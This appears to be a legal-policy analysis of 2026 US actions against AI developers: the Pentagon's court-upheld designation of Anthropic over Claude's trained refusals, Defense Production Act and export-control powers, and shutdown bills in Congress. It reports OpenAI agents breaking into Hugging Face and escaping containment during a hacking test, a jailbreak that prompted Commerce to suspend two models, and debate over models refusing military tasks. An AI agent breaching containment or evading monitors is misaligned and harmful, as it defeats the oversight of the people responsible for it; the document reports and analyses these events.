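On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. His argument depends on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 Act. Anthropic said that the neighbouring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", show that the word implies bad intent. Katsas read it more plainly, as arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, the Act covers Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks, because the training controls how the product works and denies the customer some of its uses. RedState quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions", but he thought the motive irrelevant because the Act concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why.

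Katsas then explained why built-in restrictions make a military system less reliable. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and the dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Since Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

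This is compatible with Lin's finding that the restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The two judges were considering different stages: before delivery, Anthropic decides what the model learns to refuse, but it has no way to enforce anything afterwards. The difference matters to a commander. Claude carries on working if the Pentagon breaks a contractual ban, and Anthropic can complain or end the contract if it ever finds out. But if the ban is trained into the model, Claude refuses on the spot, and it may misjudge where the ban applies. A model trained to avoid autonomous killing might, for example, refuse to help a missile-defence system that has to fire faster than a person can decide.

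Katsas's concern is therefore strong for restrictions trained into the model but fairly weak for contractual ones. It is unclear how much the military version of Claude refused. The refusals Lin describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Removing Anthropic would not remove the risk, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and any model can fail in ways nobody predicted.

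Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the ruling. At the hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). In her view, Congress wrote the 2018 Act to protect government systems against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

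Her point about openness is strong. A customer who knows about a restriction can test for it, plan around it or choose another product, but can do none of that about a hidden defect. A special power to exclude suppliers without warning is meant for hidden defects. But Katsas has the stronger argument on the wording, because Congress wrote "any person" where it could have repeated "an adversary" from the older statute.

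### How both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different decisions under different laws, and section 3252, unlike the 2018 Act, requires an adversary. Katsas did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires ill intent, or her finding that Anthropic had none, according to Channel 24's *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати Anthropic через обмеження Claude*, a Ukrainian report on the judgment. As Katsas reads the 2018 Act, it can cover a company that acts in good faith.

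The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. A contractor that builds software for the Air Force cannot use Claude on that project but can use it for other customers. Civilian agencies can also use Claude, because Lin blocked Trump's order that they stop using it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement and to look for both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology.

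The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, in the same dispute. Lin found that he acted largely because of what Anthropic had said in public, while Katsas found that he acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. It is not very likely that he had a different motive for each designation, so one of the two courts has probably misread the evidence, and neither has authority over the other.

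They also disagree about whether the Pentagon had to warn Anthropic beforehand. Katsas thought it enough that the Pentagon told Anthropic promptly afterwards and let it contest the decision. Anthropic did not receive an answer to its request for reconsideration until early June, three months after the exclusion began. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. In that case the court required the government to give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and hear a reply before applying the label, unless it could show a particular need for haste. The 2018 Act's express exception for urgency helps the Pentagon, but it is hard to see why the exclusion was urgent when the Pentagon planned to keep using Anthropic's product for up to six months.

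### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's four complaints. Anthropic says the majority stretched a law about hostile foreigners until it "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and excused Hegseth for skipping the Act's notice and response procedure on the ground that following it would not have changed his mind. It also says the majority departed from the court's earlier decisions on fair process and ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

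The complaint about procedure deserves attention whatever one thinks of Anthropic. If procedural errors count as harmless because the official was set on the result, then the more set on a result officials are, the less reason they have to follow the rules.

Most of the outside support has gone to Anthropic. At the panel stage it had briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Thayer filed the only brief for the government. On 20 October, MeriTalk reports, 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, supported the request for a rehearing. They argued that Hegseth had reached his conclusion first and supplied the reasons later, and warned that no developer could keep a promise to build safe products if any safeguard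 the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

On 10 November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026). Those statements could support either side, because a company that calls its product dangerous gives the government a reason to want control over it but also has a reason to limit how customers use it. The government filed its opposition on 18 November and argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with Katsas's reading of "manipulate", which would cover any supplier that designs its product to refuse something the government wants.

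By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts refuse most requests for a full-court hearing. If this court refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

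### Who now sets the limits on a military AI

Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove its bans or the Pentagon to accept them. An American developer may still decide what it will not sell to the military, but as the law stands, it then risks losing the whole defence market, including sales to contractors for defence work. It should not lose its other customers, since the government has conceded that Hegseth had no authority to take those away. Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. With the widest of them blocked since March, it went public in November at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

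Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the Pentagon's lawyers answer that question first, often about classified work that no court will ever see. If they change their reading of the law, the permitted uses change without a new negotiation. A company that wants firmer limits has to write them into the contract before it signs. In June, Trump issued a memorandum that made it harder to add limits later. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes the memorandum as barring suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first.

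European law leaves even more to the contract. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on.

Excluding Anthropic worked because the Pentagon had other suppliers. By 1 May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for AI on its classified systems, and in September its chief technology officer said that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved off Anthropic. The move took more than six months, even with several near-equal suppliers available. The limits of this approach showed within weeks of the designation, when government agencies sought out Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

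## Orders the executive can already give: compelled supply and export controls

Excluding a supplier does not help a government that still wants its product. The US government can instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. The executive can also use export controls to stop a company from giving its technology to foreigners. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. In June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order that led the company to switch off its two best models for every customer.

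### The powers in the Defense Production Act

The Act's main compulsory powers are in section 4511(a) of Title 50 of the US Code. The president can give priority to any contract he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Federal agencies routinely do this by putting a rating on an order, which the supplier must fill before its unrated orders. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government already buys software and IT services this way. A supplier cannot decline such a contract, because the president can also "require acceptance and performance" from anyone he finds capable of the work.

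The president also has the power of allocation, which lets him decide who gets which materials, services and facilities, and attach whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used it since. Under the Act, the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that he cannot meet defence needs otherwise without causing real hardship.

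Title VII of the Act also authorizes the government to collect information. President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he ordered AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, objected that the Act exists to increase production and secure physical goods, and that Biden's reporting rules had little to do with either. Officials do need to ask companies questions to judge what an industry can supply, but that justification weakens as the questions move from supply to safety. Trump revoked the order at the start of his second term.

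The Defense Production Act also provides for voluntary agreements. In June 2026 Trump invoked that section so that arms makers could work together on munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

Under a 2012 executive order, the Pentagon decides what the military needs and can place rated orders itself, but the Commerce Department writes the rules for most industrial goods and services and controls their allocation. So Hegseth would have needed Commerce's help to carry out the more ambitious versions of his threat.

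### When a supplier may refuse

Commerce's rules on refusal are in section 700.13 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A supplier must turn down a rated order that it cannot deliver on time, and offer the earliest date it can manage. It may also turn down an order on several other grounds, three of which could matter to an AI developer:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
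- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The exception for a company's own use could protect a model the developer has never released, which may well be its most capable one.

Commerce can set these grounds aside by directing the supplier to accept the order. The statute protects an owner more securely, because Commerce cannot change it and a company can ask a court to decide whether an order exceeds it. Refusing without a good legal reason is dangerous, since a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a judge to order compliance.

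### First place in the queue

The easiest demand to defend is for priority access to the existing model on its existing terms, because the government can point to the plain words of the Act and to decades of practice. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush used the Act to keep electricity and gas flowing to California during an energy crisis, and that officials used it in 2017 to get food and water to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. The owner could dispute delivery dates and capacity but little else. If serving the Pentagon meant breaking promises to other customers, the Act would give the company some protection from their claims.

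But a priority order would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. Anthropic had never denied the Pentagon access to Claude, and an order on the company's usual terms would have left both of its bans in force. Priority would matter more if computing power were short or if one company had a dominant system. The military might then leave little capacity for anyone else, and civilian customers could argue that the president was controlling their market without making the findings the Act requires.

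### The same model without the contract's limits

Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic was about contractual bans, so his most likely demand was for the same Claude without those bans. The government would argue that removing them changes only the terms of sale, since the weights and capabilities stay the same. Its strongest statutory support is the allocation power, through which Congress let the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks fit.

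Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody Claude without them. It could add that the Pentagon was refusing its regularly established terms, which is a listed ground for rejecting an order. The government has a decent answer to that too, because Anthropic had already negotiated looser terms for its government version, which makes it hard to say which of its terms are "regularly established". But Anthropic had never given up the two bans in dispute.

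The government's main weakness is that this use departs far from the Act's history. Joel Dodge, a specialist in industrial policy at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to compel it to make a product it considered unsafe. Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they expect Congress to have clearly granted any executive power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently relied on that doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

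It would help the government that a single contract with one software company is a much smaller matter than tariffs on most of the world's goods. Anthropic would have to persuade the court to look at the principle instead. If the president can delete these two bans, he can delete any condition a supplier attaches to a sale, including conditions that protect people outside the contract. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but he quotes another analyst, Charlie Bullock, who says neither side has a sure win. Bullock's assessment seems right.

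Even a complete victory would remove only the contractual bans. Any refusal that Anthropic has trained into the model would remain.

### A model retrained to drop its limits

To remove those refusals, the government would have to order the company to retrain the model. It could argue that the Act covers "services", which Congress defined to include the development of a critical technology. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have also said that companies can be required to supply things they do not ordinarily make.

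Baker rejects that view because he thinks Congress would have granted such a power clearly if it had intended to. A developer could also cite the rule that lets suppliers refuse orders for items they do not supply. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* supports that argument on technical grounds, arguing that the limits shape how the whole model reasons, so removing them produces a different system whose behaviour in dangerous settings is hard to predict.

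Anthropic already makes such variants, Claude Gov and Mythos, so a judge might conclude that another is ordinary customisation of the kind that defence suppliers do for the military. The argument that retraining creates a new product is therefore weaker for Anthropic than for a company that sells everyone the same model.

The closest precedents are two cases involving Apple. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered the company to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after finding another way into the phone. In a drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused a similar request, even though Apple could already extract the data from that phone without writing new software. The judge concluded that the government wanted the court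 to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". No appeals court ruled on either case.

The Apple cases help an AI developer less than they seem to, because the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. That law does not itself authorise anyone to compel production, whereas the Defense Production Act (DPA) does. An AI developer can still draw on the reluctance some judges showed to make a company build something that undermines its own product.

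Anthropic would also argue under the First Amendment that deciding what a model refuses is an editorial choice, so an order to train the refusals out would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends. The claim looks fairly weak for a model on a classified network, because the public would never see its answers and officers would not take a list of targets as Anthropic's opinion. It would be stronger if the government wanted to change the model that ordinary customers use.

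The government's most serious difficulty with forced retraining is practical. Retraining depends on skilled staff who are free to resign, and a judge cannot easily tell a half-hearted attempt from a hard problem. It is obvious when a tank factory ignores an order, because no tanks arrive, but a reluctant AI company could deliver a model with flaws that take months to find. The Pentagon could avoid relying on the company's staff by demanding the weights and retraining the model itself, but it would then be taking property as well as buying a service.

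### A threat without an order

Once the government issues a DPA order, the company can challenge it. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which can happen within days. A judge has much less to review when the government has only threatened an order, because the official has made no written finding and has not had to choose between the demands described above. The company still has to consider the cost of a lawsuit, the risk of prosecution and the reaction of its customers and investors. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's observation that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". The pressure on Anthropic was greater because its main rivals had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

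In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars officials from threatening legal sanctions to make private parties punish or suppress speech on the government's behalf. A threat that concerns only the terms of a military contract is harder to challenge on that ground.

In this case the threat failed, and Hegseth chose the supply-chain-risk designation over a DPA order. He had weakened his position by threatening both to compel the product's supply and to ban it, a contradiction that later counted against the government in Judge Lin's court. Such threats can still do harm. Anthropic's refusal became public because the company announced it, but a company that gives in has good reason to keep quiet, so successful threats are the least likely to become known.

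### An Act about to expire

Most of the DPA's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the more recent from October to November 2025.

The DPA is currently due to expire on 11 December 2026. It was to expire on 30 September, but a stopgap spending law extended it, as set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). At the end of November, lawmakers had no agreed plan for what would follow, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Another stopgap looked inevitable, and the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March. No longer-term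 renewal of the DPA is known to have become law by the end of November.

If the Act did lapse, the military could still place compulsory orders for its own use under an older law, the Selective Service Act. Congress wrote that law for articles and materials, which makes it a poor fit for an AI model that runs in a data centre.

The DPA Modernization Act, a proposed reform, has wide support. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In June, Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill in July, but the Senate had not voted on its own version by late October. By then, neither the reform bill nor the amendment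 had changed the DPA.

Davidson's text deletes "or appropriate" from section 4511(a), so the president would have to consider an order necessary. That would be hard to justify while several companies sell nearly equal models, but easy if one of them had a dominant system. The president could control general distribution in the civilian market only in a declared emergency, for up to a year plus one possible 180-day extension. But the text also raises the maximum fine to $100,000 and lets the president waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If AI models count as critical technologies, he might be able to waive the rules that allow a supplier to refuse.

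### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official later confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

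Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as the only way to be sure of complying. Online services do not normally check their users' citizenship, and Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

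Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic understood from officials that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, describes reports that the information came from Amazon and that the White House worried about China gaining access to Mythos. Amazon would be an awkward source because it sells Anthropic's models and is one of the company's largest investors.

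Anthropic said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard for recalls to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It had an obvious interest in making these claims, and the government has not published evidence that would let anyone else check them. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a fair and transparent process set out in law.

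Outside reactions to the order were mostly hostile. Dean Ball, who worked briefly on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar the British from American models. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

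On 30 June, after 18 days, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day. Anthropic gave no reason in the announcement, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, and Commerce is not known to have given one in public. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness, or officials may have decided that it was as minor as the company said or that the cost to American businesses was too high. Customers who got their access back could not tell which explanation was right, or whether they might lose access again.

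### The legal basis and the lack of review

In its statement, Anthropic mentions "national security authorities" but names no statute. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department regulates exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department can send a letter requiring one company to get a licence for a particular product, without first writing a general rule. It did this in 2022 when it restricted Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China.

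The 2018 Act can apply inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The rule fits Anthropic's foreign engineers quite well, because they may work directly with the model's code. It is much harder to apply to customers, who receive Fable's answers but never its code or weights. Commerce has generally not treated remote use of software as an export of that software. In 2024 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the Act, which suggests that many members doubted whether the Act already covered it.

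The order's breadth is another weakness. In the 2018 Act, Congress declared that officials should use export controls only as far as necessary and after considering the effect on the American economy. If the worry was China, it is hard to see why Commerce had to cut off Canadians and Anthropic's British staff too.

A company has few ways to press such arguments in court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic relied on for part of its California case against the Pentagon. Courts can still hear a constitutional claim, or a claim that officials plainly exceeded their powers, but the second kind is very hard to win. A company may also appeal to a senior official at Commerce, the department that issued the order, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal. Anthropic is not known to have sued, and access returned before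 most lawsuits would have made much progress. A wilful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The Constitution might offer developers more protection. In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court that covers California held that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment because the code was a form of expression. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. A developer that wanted to publish its weights could make a similar argument. One that sells access to a closed model would have more trouble, since it has chosen to keep the code secret.

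### Forcing supply and forcing withholding

Within four months, the same administration threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude and ordered it to withhold Fable and Mythos. The two actions are easier to reconcile than Anthropic's supporters suggest. A missile manufacturer has to fill the Pentagon's rated orders first and cannot sell abroad without a licence, and this isn't usually seen as contradictory. In both cases the government wants the product for its own forces and wants to keep it from others. The comparison fails because no missile has hundreds of millions of people relying on it for their daily work.

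An order to withhold AI is much easier to enforce than an order to supply it. Anthropic could obey the June order in an evening by closing a channel, and anyone could see that it had done so. Compelled supply needs the company's continuing effort, and compelled retraining needs the best efforts of people who may object to the task. Orders to withhold also come with weaker legal safeguards. A supplier that receives a DPA order has a published list of grounds for refusal and a reasonable chance of getting a judge to consider the statute. A company that receives an export-control letter has neither, and the officials who sent it may never have to explain their decision in public.

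Customers who lose a service this way are unlikely to be compensated. If the hospital's security team had been using Fable to repair its systems that Friday, the team would have lost the tool without warning. Anthropic could have said that it was following a legal order, and Commerce that it had restricted only foreigners. A hospital in Germany would have been worse off, because Germans could not even vote against the officials responsible. China has the same kind of power. In 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

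The next American order may be narrower. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need checks on users' nationality. A company with such checks could shut out foreigners and keep serving Americans, but that would make these orders easier for the government to issue, and so probably more common.

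In September Trump said that the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws already let the government restrain dangerous AI. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts warn nobody has tested the Act against frontier models. A president might try to slow a company by allocating its computing power to defence work, but he would have to show that defence needed the computers. Export controls cut off American users in June only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Neither the Act nor export control law clearly lets the president order an American company to stop running a model for Americans. The shutdown powers proposed in Congress would fill that gap.

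## What Congress can demand: documents, one-company laws and shutdown orders

Congress could pass an Act giving the executive the power to order a shutdown. That takes a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each to override a veto. A committee can act much sooner and without the president, but it can demand only information.

### From a letter to a contempt case

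An inquiry usually starts with a letter asking for answers and documents. Any member of Congress can send one, and a company can legally ignore it. If the company does not comply, a committee can issue a subpoena, a binding order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone, while a Senate chair usually needs a committee vote or the consent of the committee's senior member from the other party. Most disputes end in negotiation between the two sides' lawyers over which documents are relevant and who may see them.

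If the company still refuses, the committee can ask the full chamber to hold it or its executives in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. Contempt carries up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for ignoring a House subpoena. But the Justice Department answers to the president, so an owner on good terms with him has less to fear from a referral.

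The chamber can also ask a federal judge to order compliance. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to do this in 2016 against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising site. About ten months after the subpoena, the judge ordered him to hand over the documents. An AI model under investigation could become obsolete in that time.

The Supreme Court has tied Congress's power to demand information to lawmaking. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), it upheld a Senate subpoena to an Ohio banker whose brother had been attorney general during a corruption scandal. The Court reasoned that Congress cannot legislate well without information, so it may compel private citizens to provide information on any subject it could pass a law about. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court set aside the conviction of a union organiser who had refused to name former Communists to a House committee. The committee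 had never made its subject clear, so he could not tell whether its questions were relevant. The Court added that Congress may not expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure.

A committee that is considering an AI safety law can easily meet this test. A company that disagrees can rarely sue to block the subpoena, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the Constitution shields committees from such suits. The company has to refuse to comply, risk contempt and raise its objection as a defence.

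Trade secrecy doesn't reliably protect a company either. No general rule entitles a company to keep its secrets from Congress, and each committee decides which claims of confidentiality to accept. If a senator reveals a secret at a hearing, the Constitution protects the senator from being sued over it. In practice, a developer might let staff read documents in a secure room, or persuade the committee to leave out model weights and unfixed security flaws. Most members would see the sense in that, since publishing them would help thieves.

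### The inquiries into OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, told Sam Altman in a letter that he was opening an investigation. He asked 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents by 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hawley thought OpenAI "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and he complained that it had redacted important details from its report. He also said he would look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", according to CyberScoop. That subject is so broad that OpenAI could reasonably ask, as Watkins did, how a particular question was relevant.

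Neither Hawley nor OpenAI has said publicly what the company handed over, and there was no public sign of a subpoena by early December. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also wrote to Altman on 9 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that he asked about earlier containment failures, the websites the agents had used to coordinate, and limits on the independent investigators. He set a deadline of 24 September, and what came of his request is also unclear.

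Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, asked OpenAI for the logs of what the agents did. OpenAI answered on 31 August by referring him to a conference presentation, a blog post and reports that were already public. Casar replied, in a letter his office posted, that the response was "insufficient" because the logs were missing, though he thought it revealed significant security errors, including badly built test environments. As a member of the minority party, he could not force OpenAI to hand over the logs.

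Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so Hawley will lose his chairmanship and Casar will be in the majority. Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which pursued Backpage, and he may become its chairman.

The committee can compel OpenAI to provide testimony and papers, but it cannot stop a training run, rewrite a model's instructions or dismiss Altman. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The evidence a committee publishes can still help others, such as the hospital in the opening case, which could use evidence from a hearing to work out whom to sue.

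### Laws aimed at one company

Congress has more power when it legislates, but the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that declare a particular person guilty and punish them without a trial. The English Parliament used such laws to execute or ruin its enemies. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court used this ban to strike down a law that stopped the salaries of three named federal employees whom a House committee had accused of subversion.

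A law that names someone is a bill of attainder only if it also punishes them. Courts ask whether the law's burden resembles a traditional punishment such as confiscation or exclusion from a profession, whether the law reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether Congress meant to punish.

Richard Nixon lost on all these points in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). After resigning, he made an agreement that would eventually have let him destroy the White House tapes. Congress responded with a law that put his tapes and papers in government custody and left the courts to decide any compensation. Although the law named only Nixon, the Court found that he was "a legitimate class of one" because earlier presidents' papers were already in presidential libraries and only his were in danger of destruction.

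The owner of a dominant system might also be a class of one, because if only one company had an AI that could disable a country's power grid, Congress would have a reason to regulate that company that did not apply to its rivals. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on bills of attainder protects companies, but lower courts have usually assumed that it does. In 2002 a federal appeals court used the ban to strike down a New York law that made the utility Consolidated Edison bear the costs of a shutdown at its nuclear plant. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law barring federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, because it saw the law as a precaution against hacking.

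The most relevant precedent for a forced sale is the 2024 law on TikTok. Congress named the app and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and barred American app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The D.C. Circuit rejected the bill-of-attainder argument, partly because ByteDance could sell the business and keep the money. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered only the First Amendment and upheld the law unanimously. It accepted that Congress could act to stop China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, but stressed that its ruling was narrow.

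A law forcing an American founder to sell an AI company would have less support from that ruling, because no foreign adversary would control the company. Congress would have to justify the law by the danger of the system itself. Its lawyers would probably advise it to set a threshold for computing power or capability instead of naming the company. Such a law might cover only one developer today, but it would also apply to the next one to reach the threshold. The threshold would be less convincing if members had spent the debate promising to punish the founder.

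The TikTok law also depended on the president to enforce it. Congress had passed it and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld it, but Trump took office the day after the deadline and declined to enforce it for a year, until investors including Oracle took control of the American business in January 2026.

### Four proposals for stopping a model

The shutdown proposals in Congress cover developers above a certain size without naming any company. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order companies to use that ability.

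The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create a wider system of safety rules, audits and emergency orders under the Commerce Department. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead its sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

Anthropic has written its own bill. According to Business Today's summary of a copy that Politico obtained, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could shut down a model. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a fourth proposal. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that their text was not yet public in September, so the terms below come from people who described the talks to the press.

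| Proposal | Systems covered | Trigger | Who orders a halt | Court role | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Systems needing over $100 million of computing at cloud prices, from companies that sell access and earned at least $500 million from them the year before | An incident outside testing: 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, or loss of control | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | D.C. Circuit can review the order afterwards | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order, $2 million a day for other violations |
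| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those in internal use | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Secretary of commerce | Washington trial court can review final orders; ordinary challenges to provisional orders must wait | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
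| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models; exact threshold not reported | Foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Judge decides before the halt | Not reported |
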